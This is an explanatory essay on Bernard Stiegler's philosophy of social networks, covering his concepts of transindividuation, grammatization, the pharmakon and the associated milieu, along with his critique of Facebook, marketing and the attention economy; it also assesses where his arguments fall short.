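# Bernard Stiegler on Social Networks and Relational Ecology

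## What ideas does Stiegler's argument about social networks rest on?

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher of technology. In two essays, "The Most Precious Good in the Era of Social Technologies" and "Relational Ecology and the Digital Pharmakon", he argued that social networking sites turn relationships between people into written records that a computer can process, and that the same process can either erode social life or renew it. Both essays rely on terms he borrowed from earlier philosophers and altered. He drew mainly on Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), who wrote about machines and about how living beings come to be what they are, and Jacques Derrida, who supervised his doctorate.

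Stiegler came to philosophy late, studying it by correspondence while in prison for armed robbery from 1978 to 1983. Before that he had dropped out of school, worked at various jobs and run a jazz bar. In 2005 he co-founded Ars Industrialis, an association that campaigned for a public and industrial policy on the media and computing technologies that shape how people think. In 2006 he created the Institute for Research and Innovation (IRI) at the Centre Pompidou, the Paris museum and arts centre, and became its director. IRI built things as well as writing about them. Halpin and Lovink (2022) write in *Another Social Network is Possible!* that he did his theoretical and technical work on social media between 2011 and 2014 at IRI, at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and in Unlike Us, a network of social media critics.

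### The essays and the web of their time

Stiegler first presented the argument in 2008, when people were talking about "Web 2.0", a loose label for sites whose visitors supplied most of the content, such as blogs, Wikipedia, YouTube and Facebook. These sites let anyone post, comment, tag and link to other users without knowing how to build a page, whereas on the earlier web a few people published pages and most people read them. *Paying Attention* (Crogan and Kinsley, 2012) recounts how opinion on the change was split. The writer Clay Shirky saw a "cognitive surplus", a store of spare time and intelligence of which Wikipedia had used about one percent of the American share. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, saw a hive mind that blunted intelligence. Stiegler found both danger and promise in the same feature of these sites, so he fits neither camp.

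"The Most Precious Good" began as a 2008 lecture on desire and social relations. Stiegler published it in French in 2012, in a collection on social networks that he edited. Patrice Riemens's English translation came out in 2013 in the *Unlike Us Reader*, which Rasch (2013) announced in *Out now* on 21 February. The text's membership figures for Facebook come from different dates. In the main text, Facebook is gaining ten million members a month and is about to pass 100 million, as it was in 2008. A footnote gives more than 700 million, and Riemens's addition to the footnote gives a billion. Stiegler also mentions the Fukushima disaster of 2011, so he revised the lecture at least once, but he still describes Facebook as it was in 2008, a site made of profiles and dialogue.

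"Relational Ecology" appeared in 2012 in volume 13 of the journal *Culture Machine*. The issue grew out of a September 2010 conference. According to *Chairs for Paying attention* (2010), it was held in Linköping, Sweden, and Stiegler was one of the keynote speakers. Crogan and Kinsley, who edited the issue, put his essay first because his philosophy of technology had done much to start the discussion.

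### How a person and a group take shape together

Simondon bases his account on individuation, the process by which a being becomes what it is, rather than on a finished individual who then deals with others. In a person, this process never finishes. It starts from a state he calls metastable, which is steady for now but has enough tension in it to change, like a supersaturated solution that stays liquid until someone drops in a crystal.

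Simondon held that a person individuates only along with a group. When a singer joins a choir, for example, she learns to breathe with the others and starts to hear her own voice differently, while her presence changes the choir's sound. For Simondon, these changes are two sides of one process. With termites, by contrast, he took the colony rather than the single insect to be the living unit. Stiegler insists on this difference because human groups bring people together but also leave them room to separate, whereas a termite cannot leave its colony. He uses Aristotle's word *philia*, which covers more than friendship, for the bond that holds people together in these groups.

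The process can also run backwards. If the choir starts miming to a backing track, its members gradually lose the ability to sing together and part of what made each of them a singer. Stiegler called this disindividuation. He also thought Simondon had underrated technology. In Stiegler's version, tools change along with people and groups, and a choir that reads from printed scores is a different choir from one that learned everything by ear.

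Stiegler (2012), in *Interobjectivity and Transindividuation*, defines transindividuation as a process in which people who are shaping one another come to agree on what something means, whether a word, a thing, a practice or a ritual. Through this process, some of what people work out between themselves becomes a rule. For example, two flatmates might argue for a month about what counts as a clean kitchen, then settle on a standard that neither has ever stated. A third person who moves in sees that standard as simply how things are done. In "The Most Precious Good", Stiegler adds that such a rule works better because it is mostly unconscious.

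People who agree in this sense can still be in conflict. Stiegler notes that dialogue can deepen a quarrel, and people who share a signification may still give it different meanings. One flatmate may take the kitchen rule as courtesy and the other as nagging. The rule also changes, because newcomers alter what they inherit. Stiegler made the same point about teaching in *Making a Mouk* (2016), where he held that transmitting knowledge always transforms it.

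It is open to dispute how much of this Simondon would have accepted. *Discusiones simondonianas entre las tecnologías digitales y lo transindividual* (Heredia, 2024) surveys rival attempts to apply Simondon to digital technology, starting with a 1990s debate between Stiegler and the philosopher Muriel Combes. The two essays therefore present Stiegler's interpretation of Simondon's concepts, not a neutral account of them.

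### Memory outside the body

Shared rules need something to carry them from one person to the next, and some of the carriers are ordinary objects, such as inherited furniture, tools and keepsakes. Stiegler calls memory held in objects tertiary retention, because he adds it to two kinds of retention described by Edmund Husserl, the German philosopher who analysed our consciousness of time. Primary retention is keeping the note that has just sounded in mind while hearing the next one, without which a listener would hear no melody. Secondary retention is remembering the song the next day. A recording of the song is an example of tertiary retention. It is the same each time it plays, but the second hearing differs from the first because the listener now waits for the chorus. Memory stored outside the body thus affects what people perceive, as well as what they can look up afterwards.

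He traces this kind of memory back to stone tools. In Ars Industrialis' *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis*, he follows the archaeologist André Leroi-Gourhan in treating technology as a third layer of memory, on top of the genome and the nervous system. A shaped flint preserves the gesture that made it, so one generation can pass on what it has learned non-biologically. People didn't make flints to store memory, though. Techniques designed for that purpose came much later, and writing is the most important of them.

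Writing brings grammatization, a term that Stiegler adapts from the linguist Sylvain Auroux. It means breaking a continuous flow into discrete units, as the alphabet does to speech with fewer than thirty characters. A recipe does the same to a sauce that a cook makes by feel, dividing the process into grams, minutes and steps. A stranger can then copy the sauce. A restaurant chain can cost it, standardise it and check that its staff comply. Another cook can decide that the third step is wrong and write a better one. Stiegler attributes these powers to grammatization in general: reproduction, computation and control, and criticism. His hopes for social networks rest on criticism, which he thinks no one can have without the other powers.

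In Stiegler's account, grammatization has spread from language to workers' gestures and then to social relations. The machine tools of the industrial revolution grammatized the worker's gestures, and the worker's skill passed into the machine. Ars Industrialis' *Vocabulary* defines relational technologies as those that put people in relation and also record the relation. Social networking sites are the most visible kind. When someone accepts a friend request, the site creates an entry that software can count, sort and use to sell advertising, whereas two people who meet for coffee leave no record of their relationship.

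The list of stages is persuasive as a description of what machines can now record, but it doesn't show that each stage affects people in the same way. A site that records friendships still needs the friends, for example, while a factory can do without a craftsman once it has broken the craftsman's movement into steps.

### Remedy and poison

The worry that external memory weakens people is at least as old as Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the god Theuth, who offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a *pharmakon*, or remedy, for forgetfulness. Thamus replies that writing will make people more forgetful, because they will rely on external marks instead of exercising their memories, and that they will seem wise without being so. *Pharmakon* means poison as well as remedy, so the word fits both views.

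Derrida built "Plato's Pharmacy" on that double sense. Plato contrasts living memory in the soul with dead memory on the page, but Derrida argued that the two cannot be separated, because living memory already depends on signs that it can repeat. Ars Industrialis illustrates this with Plato's *Meno*, in which an enslaved boy works out a geometrical proof by drawing in the sand. His thoughts slip away as he has them, but the drawing keeps each result while he takes the next step, and he would not reach the proof without it. Here external memory makes possible the knowledge that Thamus feared it would destroy.

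Stiegler extended the idea from writing to technology as a whole. Abbinnett's *The Politics of Spirit in Stiegler’s Techno-Pharmacology* traces the concept from one philosopher to the other. Interviewed by Heidenreich and Weber-Stein in *Bernard Stiegler* (2024), Stiegler dated his own use of it to about 2000. His everyday example is the mobile phone. It stores every number its owner needs, so the owner no longer knows any of them and discovers this when the phone goes missing.

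Storing information in a phone helps its owner but also lets the owner's memory lapse, whatever the owner intends. This argument differs from the familiar view that tools are neutral and everything depends on the user. *Transindividuation* (Stiegler and Rogoff, 2010) reprints notes for a 2010 lecture series in which Stiegler describes the task as getting the most from the curative effects and reducing the toxic ones, with no prospect of removing the poison entirely. For Ars Industrialis, a pharmakon makes care possible and also requires it.

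The claim that every technology is a pharmakon, both remedy and poison, does not establish how much of each a particular site contains, or for whom. Ars Industrialis accepts that a society may have to prohibit a pharmakon whose poison proves unmanageable, and says nuclear power raises this question. The concept therefore gives an investigator reason to look for a good and a bad effect with a common cause, but no guarantee that the good one can be achieved.

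### From a turbine to a language

The last concept, the associated milieu, comes from engineering. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), Simondon describes a turbine designed by the French engineer Jean Guimbal, which sits with its generator inside the water pipe of a hydroelectric plant. A generator small enough to fit there would overheat in open air, but in the pipe, oil carries heat from the windings to the casing, and the river water that drives the blades takes it away. When the turbine runs faster, it produces more heat but also churns the oil and water more, which improves the cooling.

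Guimbal's machine uses the river as one of its working parts, and the river plays that role only because the machine is running in it. With an old mill wheel, the water only pushes the wheel. An associated milieu, in this first sense, is an environment that an object needs to function and helps create by functioning.

Stiegler applies the idea to language. People pick up a language by listening and keep it going by talking, rather than receiving it from a supplier. When a new expression catches on, it changes what the next learner hears. Anyone who can follow a sentence can, in principle, answer it with another. The same holds for manners, games and cooking, and for most of what a group does together. Petit (2021), in *L’écologie de Bernard Stiegler*, summarises this sense of "milieu" as an environment that becomes people's own because they contribute to it.

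Broadcasting breaks this circuit. At a dinner table, everyone who listens can also speak, but when someone turns on the television, the family hears speech it cannot answer through the same channel. Stiegler calls this a dissociated milieu, one that separates producers from consumers and leaves most people able only to receive. Broadcasters learn something about their audience from ratings, but ratings only count viewers and don't let them reply. In "The Most Precious Good", he blames television most for the decline of older social networks, because it bypassed the ties between generations. He connects it with psychopower, the control of behaviour through the capture of attention, which is exercised above all through marketing. Families do talk about what they watch, so a dissociated medium can exist within an associated one. We would need evidence beyond the definition to know how much damage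 it does there.

The web restores the missing channel because readers can publish over the same network they read on. Ars Industrialis therefore describes the internet and the web as an associated technological environment for contribution, though one that commercial interests largely control. The group uses "relational ecology" to mean a politics of caring for such an environment, which would, among other things, connect global networks to local ones in the places where people form groups.

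Stiegler moves from turbine to society by analogy, and his argument is weaker wherever the analogy is treated as a deduction. Simondon had partly prepared for this move by describing memory as the associated milieu of individuation. The analogy preserves a structure in which a thing and its surroundings help each other work, but it doesn't provide a test of success for a society. An engineer knows that the cooling has failed when the generator burns out, but nothing comparable can be measured in a society, and people disagree about what it would mean for one to run well.

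The two cases also differ in what contributing means. Speakers contribute to a language by changing its rules, whereas the river contributes to the turbine but cannot change its design. Stiegler also applied the technical sense to digital platforms. In a late essay for Biennale Warszawa, he wrote that apps, databases and algorithms under the control of a few platforms had established an associated milieu of their own. A site that runs on its members' posts but that they cannot alter qualifies as an associated milieu in the technical sense, but not in the linguistic one.

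## What happens to friendship when a platform asks people to declare it?

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nobody would choose to live without *philia*, even with every other good. Stiegler, in *The Most Precious Good in the Era of Social Technologies*, takes his title from this passage and asks what becomes of the bond when a website has its members list their friends. He gets to an answer by way of birds, termites, a Flaubert novel and the Hopi, and he never lays out the argument in order. It runs roughly as follows:

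1. Philia binds living beings to one another, and no society can exist without it.
2. An animal can fill a missing companion's place with a substitute. Human friendship involves desire for a particular person, and so the possibility of missing that person.
3. Social networking sites require members to declare their friends, and the declaration changes the relationship.
4. A declared relationship is a written record. Like anything that undergoes grammatization, it becomes open to copying, to computation and control, and to criticism.
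5. When marketers control the records, people lose the capacity to form themselves and their groups.
6. In the Greek city, written law made the bond between citizens explicit, which strengthened both the citizens and the city.
7. People who examined their own recorded relationships could renew social life in a similar way.
8. They could do so only if the networks served social groups that include several generations.
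9. The process that destroys social life is therefore also the only road to new forms of it.

### A jackdaw's companions

Translators usually render *philia* as "friendship". Jean Lauxerois, who translated Aristotle's books on the subject into French, objected to this. Stiegler at first disagreed with him, but thinking about social networks changed his mind. Greek has a separate word for friendship, *philotès*, and Aristotle finds *philia* among birds, within families and between cities. On this reading, friendship is only one kind of *philia*, and a website might supply another.

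Stiegler illustrates philia without friendship with a story from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll about Tschock, a jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz raised by hand. Tschock treated Lorenz as its mother, following him about and calling to him for food. It later courted the maid, fed a young jackdaw it had adopted, and tried to get Lorenz to fly with it. When that failed, it joined some crows. Tschock needed a companion for each activity, but anyone available could be that companion.

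Stiegler infers that human friendship must rest on something else, which he finds in love, desire and the experience of absence. Someone whose friend has died can make new friends and still miss the old one. The bird is weak evidence about animals in general, since it grew up among humans and wild jackdaws usually keep one mate for years. But the story helps him describe his worry about Facebook clearly. A "friend" there may be someone who fills a role, such as spreading a member's reputation, and whom the member could replace without noticing.

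### The act of declaring

To join Facebook, a new member gave an email address, chose a password and started naming friends. Stiegler compares this to making a statement at a police station. He contrasts it with the meeting of Bouvard and Pécuchet, the two copy clerks in Flaubert's novel, who sit down on the same bench by chance and are soon on familiar terms. Such friends say "No fuss between us" and stop keeping track of what they owe each other.

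The declaration is also performative, meaning that it brings about what it states, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Suppose a manager sends a friend request to someone on her team. He doesn't think of her as a friend, but he accepts because a refusal would offend her, and now both have to behave like friends. Bakardjieva's *McDonaldization of Friendship* compares the new verb "friending" with what the fox tells the boy in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, that they will need each other only once the boy has tamed it. Taming takes time and leaves the boy responsible for the fox, whereas people can click to friend someone before any of that has happened, or without it ever happening.

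Stiegler then softens this contrast by suggesting that friendships may always have had a public side, because they so often start a wider circle. When two French speakers switch from *vous* to *tu*, for example, everyone in earshot learns that their relationship has changed. If so, what is new about Facebook is that it turns the declaration into a uniform entry that software can process. But Stiegler overstates what the software did when he writes that it automatically made his friends' friends his friends too. According to *The Politics of Digital Pharmacology* (Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, 2022), the site suggested likely connections, but one user still had to send a request and the other had to accept it.

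Stiegler sees two functions in Facebook. Members take shape together through dialogue, and they describe themselves through their profiles. He calls this self-description "auto-sociography". A woman who fills in her school, employer, interests and friends describes her own social life as an ethnographer would describe a village's. She may notice that everyone on her list comes from work, or that she has left out the neighbour she sees every day. Stiegler thought that if communities used this kind of reflection intelligently, it could revive social life and even bring about a more benevolent century.

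A member will not learn much about how her friendships differ from filling in a profile that cannot record the differences. Facebook put relatives, colleagues, old classmates and near strangers under the single word "friend". *Bums, bridges, and primates* (2011) explains that sociologists of networks separate strong ties, such as those with family and close friends, from weak ties with acquaintances and strangers. Cometta, in *Digital Capitalism and Friendship*, recalls that Aristotle instead divided philia by its object, so that some bonds rest on usefulness and others on pleasure or on the good. By his standard, useful contacts are one kind of friend.

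Stiegler discussed the word "friends" in a companion essay, "Five Hundred Million Friends: The Pharmacology of Friendship", published in Daniel Ross's translation in 2012. On its first page, in a passage that Halpin and Lovink quote, he asks what type of relationship "friends" refers to and how social networking technologies affect the relation that people call friendship. The subtitle applies the idea of the pharmakon to friendship, while the other essay applies it to the networks. The title matches Facebook's size in July 2010, when the average user had 130 friends, according to Informa Connect's *Facebook Hits 500M Users* (2010). That makes about 32 billion declared friendships, counting each pair once. Aristotle thought that nobody could have many friends of the fullest kind, so most of these friendships must be of some other kind, though Facebook had no other name for them.

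### Secret names and an unwritten grammar

If declaring relationships can be good for people, there should be earlier cases where writing them down helped. Stiegler starts with two where an outsider recorded the relationships.

The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss lived among the Nambikwara of Brazil, who kept their personal names secret. One day, after another girl hit her, a girl whispered her attacker's name to him in revenge. The other girl found out and told him the first girl's name. Lévi-Strauss then set the children against one another, which he admitted was "not very scrupulous", until he knew all their names and then the adults' names. When the adults found out, they scolded the children, and he learned no more.

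For Stiegler, the episode shows that social relations depend on rules and names that people keep hidden, and that a description can reveal them. He hopes that such knowledge could strengthen the relations it describes. Here the anthropologist gained the knowledge, while the Nambikwara were left with a quarrel, which is why Stiegler is drawn to a site where people describe themselves. But the girls revealed each other's names, and a Facebook member who lists her friends similarly describes them as well as herself.

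His other case is the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who analysed the grammar of the Hopi. According to Stiegler, the Hopi did not want this analysis because they knew it would destroy their culture. He then asks whether they might have had a better future if anthropology had offered them a different way of writing down the relations that made them a society. The question lets him distinguish grammatization itself from the kind that outsiders imposed. This is the least developed part of the essay, since Stiegler cites only a book by Whorf for what the Hopi wanted and why, and he leaves his own question unanswered. He also treats their refusal as a missed opportunity, although they might have refused a better written version of their language too.

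Stiegler's example of success is the Greek *polis*, or city-state. Citizenship there was, in his words, a "formally constituted friendship bond". Public law set out in writing who belonged to the city and on what terms, so citizens could read the rules of their association and argue about them. Stiegler holds that this made each citizen, and through each citizen the whole body, more of an individual. Reflexive philia is his term for a bond whose members can examine its rules. Modern states do something similar when parents register a birth and the registrar records the family. He adds that there would be no historians without such archives.

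### The digital anthill

Written records have also helped institutions control people, an argument in which Stiegler follows the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault described how an examination, whether a school test or a medical check, turns a person into a case with a file. The institution can then compare that person with others, rank them and correct them. Stiegler calls this biopower. Foucault introduced the word a year after that book and used it more broadly, to mean power over life, exercised on individual bodies and on whole populations.

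Psychopower works on attention, and companies exercise it more than states do. *Pharmacology of Desire*, a related article by Stiegler, argues in its abstract that the present economy depends less on biopower than on psychopower, which disrupts the ties between generations on which desire has always rested. When he gave the lecture behind "The Most Precious Good" in 2008, the French were protesting against Edvige, a police database that the government later abandoned. Stiegler took the danger of police files seriously but thought marketing was the newer threat. The police have to compile a file on someone, whereas members of a social network write their own. Advertisers use these files for what he calls surgical marketing, aimed at the people most likely to buy. Because the files cover relationships as well as attention, he extends "psychopower" to "psycho-socio-power".

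Stiegler calls the state this could lead to the "digital anthill". In an earlier book, *Symbolic Misery*, he had suggested that digital tracking might make people behave like insects. Ants coordinate without orders by following pheromones, chemicals that other ants give off. On a network that records everything, each member's clicks and purchases likewise become signals that steer other members. When people can no longer see or dispute these signals, they are as unable to question what guides them as an ant following a trail. According to Philosophy Now's *Symbolic Misery Volume 1 The Hyperindustrial Epoch by Bernard Stiegler*, the book also treats *stasis*, the Greek word for civil strife, as the absence of philia. This helps to explain why Stiegler says that the choice over social networks is between war and peace.

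The insect comparison leaves out the company that runs the network. A social networking firm chooses which signals reach which members, and charges for it, whereas no one owns an ant colony's pheromones or decides which ants will smell them. By 2013 Stiegler was predicting a further stage. Halpin and Lovink report a talk in which he said that digital technology would combine with neuromarketing, the use of brain science to sell things. The result would be a "neuropower" that joined biopower and psychopower in the brain.

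Stanford Humanities Center's *Friendship as Commodity* argues more modestly that Facebook turns the desire for connection into a commercial activity, rather than turning friends into objects. This is easier to defend than Stiegler's fear that computation will destroy friendship, because friendship by its nature goes beyond calculation. Telephone companies itemised calls for decades without making the callers calculating. The damage would have to come from how the records are used, such as in a ranking that rewards people for collecting contacts, and Stiegler does not explain in detail how this would happen.

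### Why the young join, and what they still lack

Stiegler thought that young adults were missing philia and joined these sites to look for it where others their age could see them, rather than out of vanity. Halpin and Lovink contrast this with the view of Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. Thiel drew on the philosopher René Girard, who argued that people learn what to want by imitating others, and he thought Facebook drove such imitation. Both explanations can be true, because people who need their peers' approval have a strong motive to copy them.

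Stiegler calls social networking sites substitutes for the social life that young adults lacked, and concedes that they might do more harm than the lack itself. He blames the lack mostly on television. He argues that television bypassed the ties between generations and infantilised parents, whose attention broadcasters sold to advertisers. As a result, children came to regard their parents as the minors of the household. Young people who left television for the internet wanted to act and not just watch, and he approved. However, his evidence for this "social desert" is slight. He cites a workshop on video games at his own institute, and does not try to separate the effect of television from that of changes in work, housing and family life over the same decades.

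Stiegler distinguishes a network, which connects people, from a group, which also brings generations together and gives the young a way to grow up within it. He makes this distinction partly because a peer can offer a young person recognition but cannot show them how to be an adult. He writes that a social network without a social group is "equivalent to a mafia", and he doubts that any network can produce a group by itself.

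Stiegler doesn't explain the comparison with a mafia, which is odd because a mafia has families, elders, initiations and strict rules, and so looks more like a group than most websites do. But a mafia isn't accountable to people outside it. If that is what Stiegler meant, bringing the generations together will not be enough, and a network also needs rules that outsiders can inspect and challenge. His proposals lean this way, since he wanted communities to use the networks to criticise the networks, and to organise their disagreements into peaceful argument.

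### Who writes the categories?

The most serious difference between Facebook and the polis is that Facebook's members did not write its rules. In classical Athens, a young man became a citizen when the men of his local district voted to enter him in its register. Any citizen could attend the assembly, which could change the law. On Facebook, the company chose the word "friend", decided what it entailed, and could change either without a vote. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein add that the software's rules for matching people stay hidden, so a member remains a mere user, subject to rules that others made.

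Another difference is that Athenian law set out what citizens owed the city and what they could demand from it, while a friend entry only gave two people access to each other's pages. The entry didn't oblige them to do anything, so it gave them less to reflect on.

The polis was also not good for everyone its laws described. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote on the register that excluded them. For them, the city's laws and register were closer to Foucault's file, a record that other people kept and acted on. This unequal polis fits Stiegler's idea of the pharmakon better than his own account of the polis does, because the same laws gave some people a bond they could examine and gave others a status they had no say in.

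Stiegler recognised the problem of ownership. *Bernard Stiegler's Networked Automatisms & Transindividuation* (dmf, 2013) reproduces the abstract of a talk he gave in Amsterdam in March 2013. He argued that digital technologies are means of publishing and that publishing produces public space, so digitisation amounts to privatising the *res publica*, the "public thing" and the origin of the word "republic". He thereby concedes most of the objection. If a company owns the public space, the example of the polis shows what Facebook lacked but gives no reason to expect Facebook to supply it.

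### The one and only road?

Stiegler calls it his fundamental thesis that whatever destroys the social is also the "one and only road" to new forms of individuation. He argues that grammatization makes criticism possible as well as control, and offers the polis as evidence that people have used it well before. If both points hold, recorded relationships are *a* road to renewal. But a process that can do both harm and good is not necessarily the only source of that good, and nothing in the essay rules out other roads.

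There seem to be alternatives to Stiegler's proposal. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein distinguish three kinds of cure. A homeopathic cure uses the thing that caused the illness, as Stiegler proposes to do with social networks. An allopathic cure opposes it, for instance by giving up the phone altogether. A heteropathic cure turns to something different. Their example is the film *T2 Trainspotting*, in which a former heroin user advises his friend to "be addicted to something else". They think this last approach is especially promising for digital technology, though they note that poorer people may have fewer alternatives. For example, joining a choir might help a lonely twenty-year-old more than an improved Facebook would. Stiegler's own approach to Facebook was allopathic. Halpin and Lovink report that he refused to use it and would not let the people he organised with use it.

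There is a better defence of the thesis than the one he gives. Once a society has writing, people who never write still live under written laws and contracts, and Plato had to write down his case against writing. Digital records of relationships have spread in the same way. A woman who has never joined a social network still appears in her friends' photographs and in the address books they upload, and joining a choir will not remove her. If she wants any say over how companies use those records, she has to find out what they contain and help change the rules that govern them. On this reading, "the only road" runs through the records rather than through Facebook, because other people will keep making records about her whatever she does.

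This reading also turns the polis from an apparent forecast into a standard for judging social networks. Stiegler attached conditions to his hopes, and he complained that Facebook had no tools for helping its members work out shared meanings. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein draw two requirements from the essay: members would have to write the selection rules themselves, as programmers do with open-source software, and the networks would have to connect with established social groups. A site would not meet either requirement merely by recording friendships. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein find that Stiegler reached a similar view about digital images. He had once expected the technology to free people, but later held that only a "political battle" could.

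## How can the same web destroy or build an associated milieu?

People who want a say in how a network records them must first notice the records, then think about them long enough to argue over the rules. Stiegler's other essay, "Relational Ecology and the Digital Pharmakon", is about this capacity for attention. According to Crogan and Kinsley, who introduced it in *Culture Machine*, its main claim is that attention is a social act as well as a mental one, and that people learn it through techniques, such as writing, that change over history. People therefore need technology to rebuild attention, even though technology can also ruin it.

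### Learning to listen

Stiegler uses "attention" to mean both concentrating on an object and taking care of it, as a nurse attends to a patient. A passage that Stiegler and Rogoff reprint links both senses to philia. On this view, destroying attention damages both minds and social bonds. But a person can concentrate on someone without caring for them, as a pickpocket does with a stranger, so evidence that people concentrate less is not by itself evidence that they care less for one another.

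Stiegler explains concentration through memory, including the memory stored in equipment. His best example is music. He told the cultural theorist Irit Rogoff that in the 1880s, subscribers to the Paris Opera received the score of a new production in advance, with a commentary and an arrangement for piano, violin and voice. They had to prepare, and middle-class families commonly included someone who could play or sing the piece at home. Stiegler's grandfather, who drove locomotives, could read music. Then the phonograph and the radio let people hear music without being able to play it, and by Stiegler's generation few people could read a score.

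Stiegler calls this a short circuit, because listeners get the music without the practice that once led to it. In a long circuit, people take up what earlier generations made, change it and pass it on. The example shows that listening well takes training and equipment as well as willpower, but it leaves out what listeners gained from the phonograph. According to Stiegler, Haydn made audiences hear a new piece three times in one sitting. Anyone with a record can do that at home, including people who could never have afforded the opera.

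### Attention for sale

The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so a wealth of information makes attention scarce. By the late 1990s several writers were describing an "attention economy". One, Michael Goldhaber, thought people would accumulate attention like property while money came to matter less. Crogan and Kinsley object that such accounts treat attention as either present or absent, with no degrees. Advertisers do much the same when they pay one price per thousand viewers, however closely those viewers watch. In the same journal issue, Tiziana Terranova argues that measuring attention this way leaves out its role in producing what a culture values.

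Stiegler also argues that selling attention depletes it. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Questions Concerning Attention and Stiegler’s Therapeutics*, describes the companies that profit from attention as destroying the forms of it that they harvest. Stiegler borrows a distinction from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles between deep and hyper attention. In deep attention, a person concentrates on one thing, such as a Dickens novel, for a long time. In hyper attention, a person switches quickly between several streams and soon gets bored. Hayles wanted teachers to connect the two, whereas Stiegler thought industry was replacing deep attention with a kind suited mainly to consumption.

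In *The Epoch of Psychopower… Between Shame and Contempt* (2025), published after his death, Stiegler writes that media capture more than six hours of attention a day in the United States, and eight and a half among the young. His figures come from the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research organisation. The larger figure counts overlapping use separately, so an hour of television with music playing counts as two. Both figures measure exposure rather than its effects.

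As evidence of the damage, Stiegler cites Frederick Zimmerman and Dimitri Christakis. He says they show that early exposure to media profoundly changes how children's synapses form. Their 2007 study in the journal *Pediatrics* compared parents' reports of what children watched before age three with their reports of attention problems five years later. It did not examine synapses. Children who had watched more entertainment programmes had more problems, but those who had watched more educational programmes did not. Parents may also put restless children in front of cartoons more often, but if the programmes did cause the problems, the result supports a complaint about commercial television better than one about television as such.

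Broadcasting also synchronises people. Hall, in *#Mysubjectivation*, quotes Stiegler's argument that a programme schedule makes one viewer's past resemble the neighbours', which leaves each of them with less of their own to bring to the group. With a personalised feed, two neighbours may see almost nothing in common. Hall thinks platforms still extend the older industries' hold on attention by tracking users and targeting them individually. Since these users don't all see the same thing, the argument about television applies to Facebook only if the harm comes from who decides what each person sees, and by what rule.

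### Who writes the labels?

Those decisions depend on metadata, data that describe and sort other data, such as a library catalogue or the date, place and names attached to a photograph. In a March 2011 interview that Hui (2011) posted in English as *Bernard Stiegler on Open Data*, Stiegler traces metadata back to clay tablets that listed the contents of other tablets. He says that whoever controls how metadata are made has power over collective memory and can influence what people debate and learn. Political, religious and industrial authorities used to have that privilege, but on the web, anyone who tags a photograph makes metadata too. Stiegler sees a shift from top-down to bottom-up production, with Wikipedia as the typical case.

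He adds that many people make metadata without realising it, through cookies or Facebook's automatic indexing. If a woman posts a picture of her brother's wedding, she writes the caption and tags the guests, while the site records who opened the picture and how long they looked. The guests can see the tags, but only the company can see the viewing times and decide how much they count in choosing what to show next. Crogan and Kinsley summarise two other essays in the *Culture Machine* issue that examine this process. Martyn Thayne's treats the "Like" button as a device that turns people's feelings about what they see into material for targeted advertising. Taina Bucher's looks at how Facebook's software determines what is relevant to a user, and so what that user doesn't see.

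People can therefore make metadata from the bottom up while a company uses it from the top down. In *What Makes Life Worth Living*, Stiegler does not set these two directions against each other. In a passage quoted in the blog post *finishing up Stiegler's "What makes life worth living"* (2016), he calls for metadata systems that represent controversies and differing perspectives as well as agreement, so that people can criticise one another with arguments that others can analyse. A count of likes can't do this because it shows only how many people approved, not what the rest disputed. The blogger finds the passage "far too acrobatic" and would cut it short, leaving readers to ask who has access to the metadata and what they can do with it.

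### One flood on three systems

Suppose a river floods a town, and a resident thinks a blocked culvert made it worse. Her options for changing the public account of the flood depend on where she tries.

| | Broadcast television | Ranked commercial feed | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she contribute? | She can ring the newsroom, which decides whether to use what she says. | She can post her photograph of the culvert at once. | She can edit the article on the flood, but she needs a published source. |
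| Can she see how contributions are sorted? | She sees the finished bulletin, but not the editors' discussion. | She sees likes and shares, and perhaps a general explanation of the ranking. | She can read the article's edit history and the editors' arguments on its talk page. |
| Can she alter the sorting? | She can only complain. | She can adjust her own settings, but the company sets the ranking. | She can change the article's categories and argue for new rules, though other editors may overrule her. |

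A user can contribute more easily to the feed than to Wikipedia, because nobody asks her for a source. But contributing is not enough for an associated milieu in the linguistic sense, and the two systems differ more in how they sort contributions. If a Wikipedia editor removes her sentence, she can find out who did it, read any reason given and reply. On the feed, her post may reach forty people instead of forty thousand without anyone removing it, and she can't tell whether readers found it dull or the software hardly showed it to anyone.

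The European Union has given users a little more control. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Users can then choose between settings, but they still have no say in designing them.

Wikipedia has weaknesses too. Most of its readers never edit, experienced volunteers can outlast a newcomer in an argument, and administrators can lock a disputed page. If no newspaper has mentioned the culvert, the rule about sources may keep it out of the article, while the feed shows her photograph to the neighbours within minutes. Wikipedia's editors also have a simpler task, since they argue over one article that everyone reads. A social network arranges a different page for every member, and nobody could debate all those pages in public. Members might debate the general rules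 for sorting their friends' news, but Wikipedia doesn't show how they could do that.

### Care and a new kind of knowledge

Relational ecology requires more than better software. In *Making a Mouk*, Stiegler argues that each new stage of grammatization begins by taking knowledge away from people, as the machine tool took the worker's skill. He calls this loss proletarianisation, widening Marx's term. New knowledge can follow, but only if people develop laws, teaching and personal disciplines around the technology. Without these, he says, the technology inevitably does more harm than good.

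Stiegler's example of recovery is the French New Wave, the film movement of the late 1950s and 1960s. The 16 mm camera and the Nagra, a portable tape recorder, helped amateurs make films when most people could only watch them. The history also supports his view that recovery takes discipline, since François Truffaut and Jean-Luc Godard spent years watching old films and writing criticism before they directed features. But one success doesn't show that recovery usually follows the loss.

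Education matters here because Stiegler regards every form of knowledge as a form of attention. Geometry, for instance, trains people to follow a proof, and he agrees with Husserl that geometry depends on writing. If digital records are a new form of writing, they should change what people can know as well as how quickly they can look it up. In "Relational Ecology", he therefore wants technology to become central to the study of knowledge. Scholars would reconsider the history of established knowledge in this light and examine the new forms of knowledge that digitisation produces.

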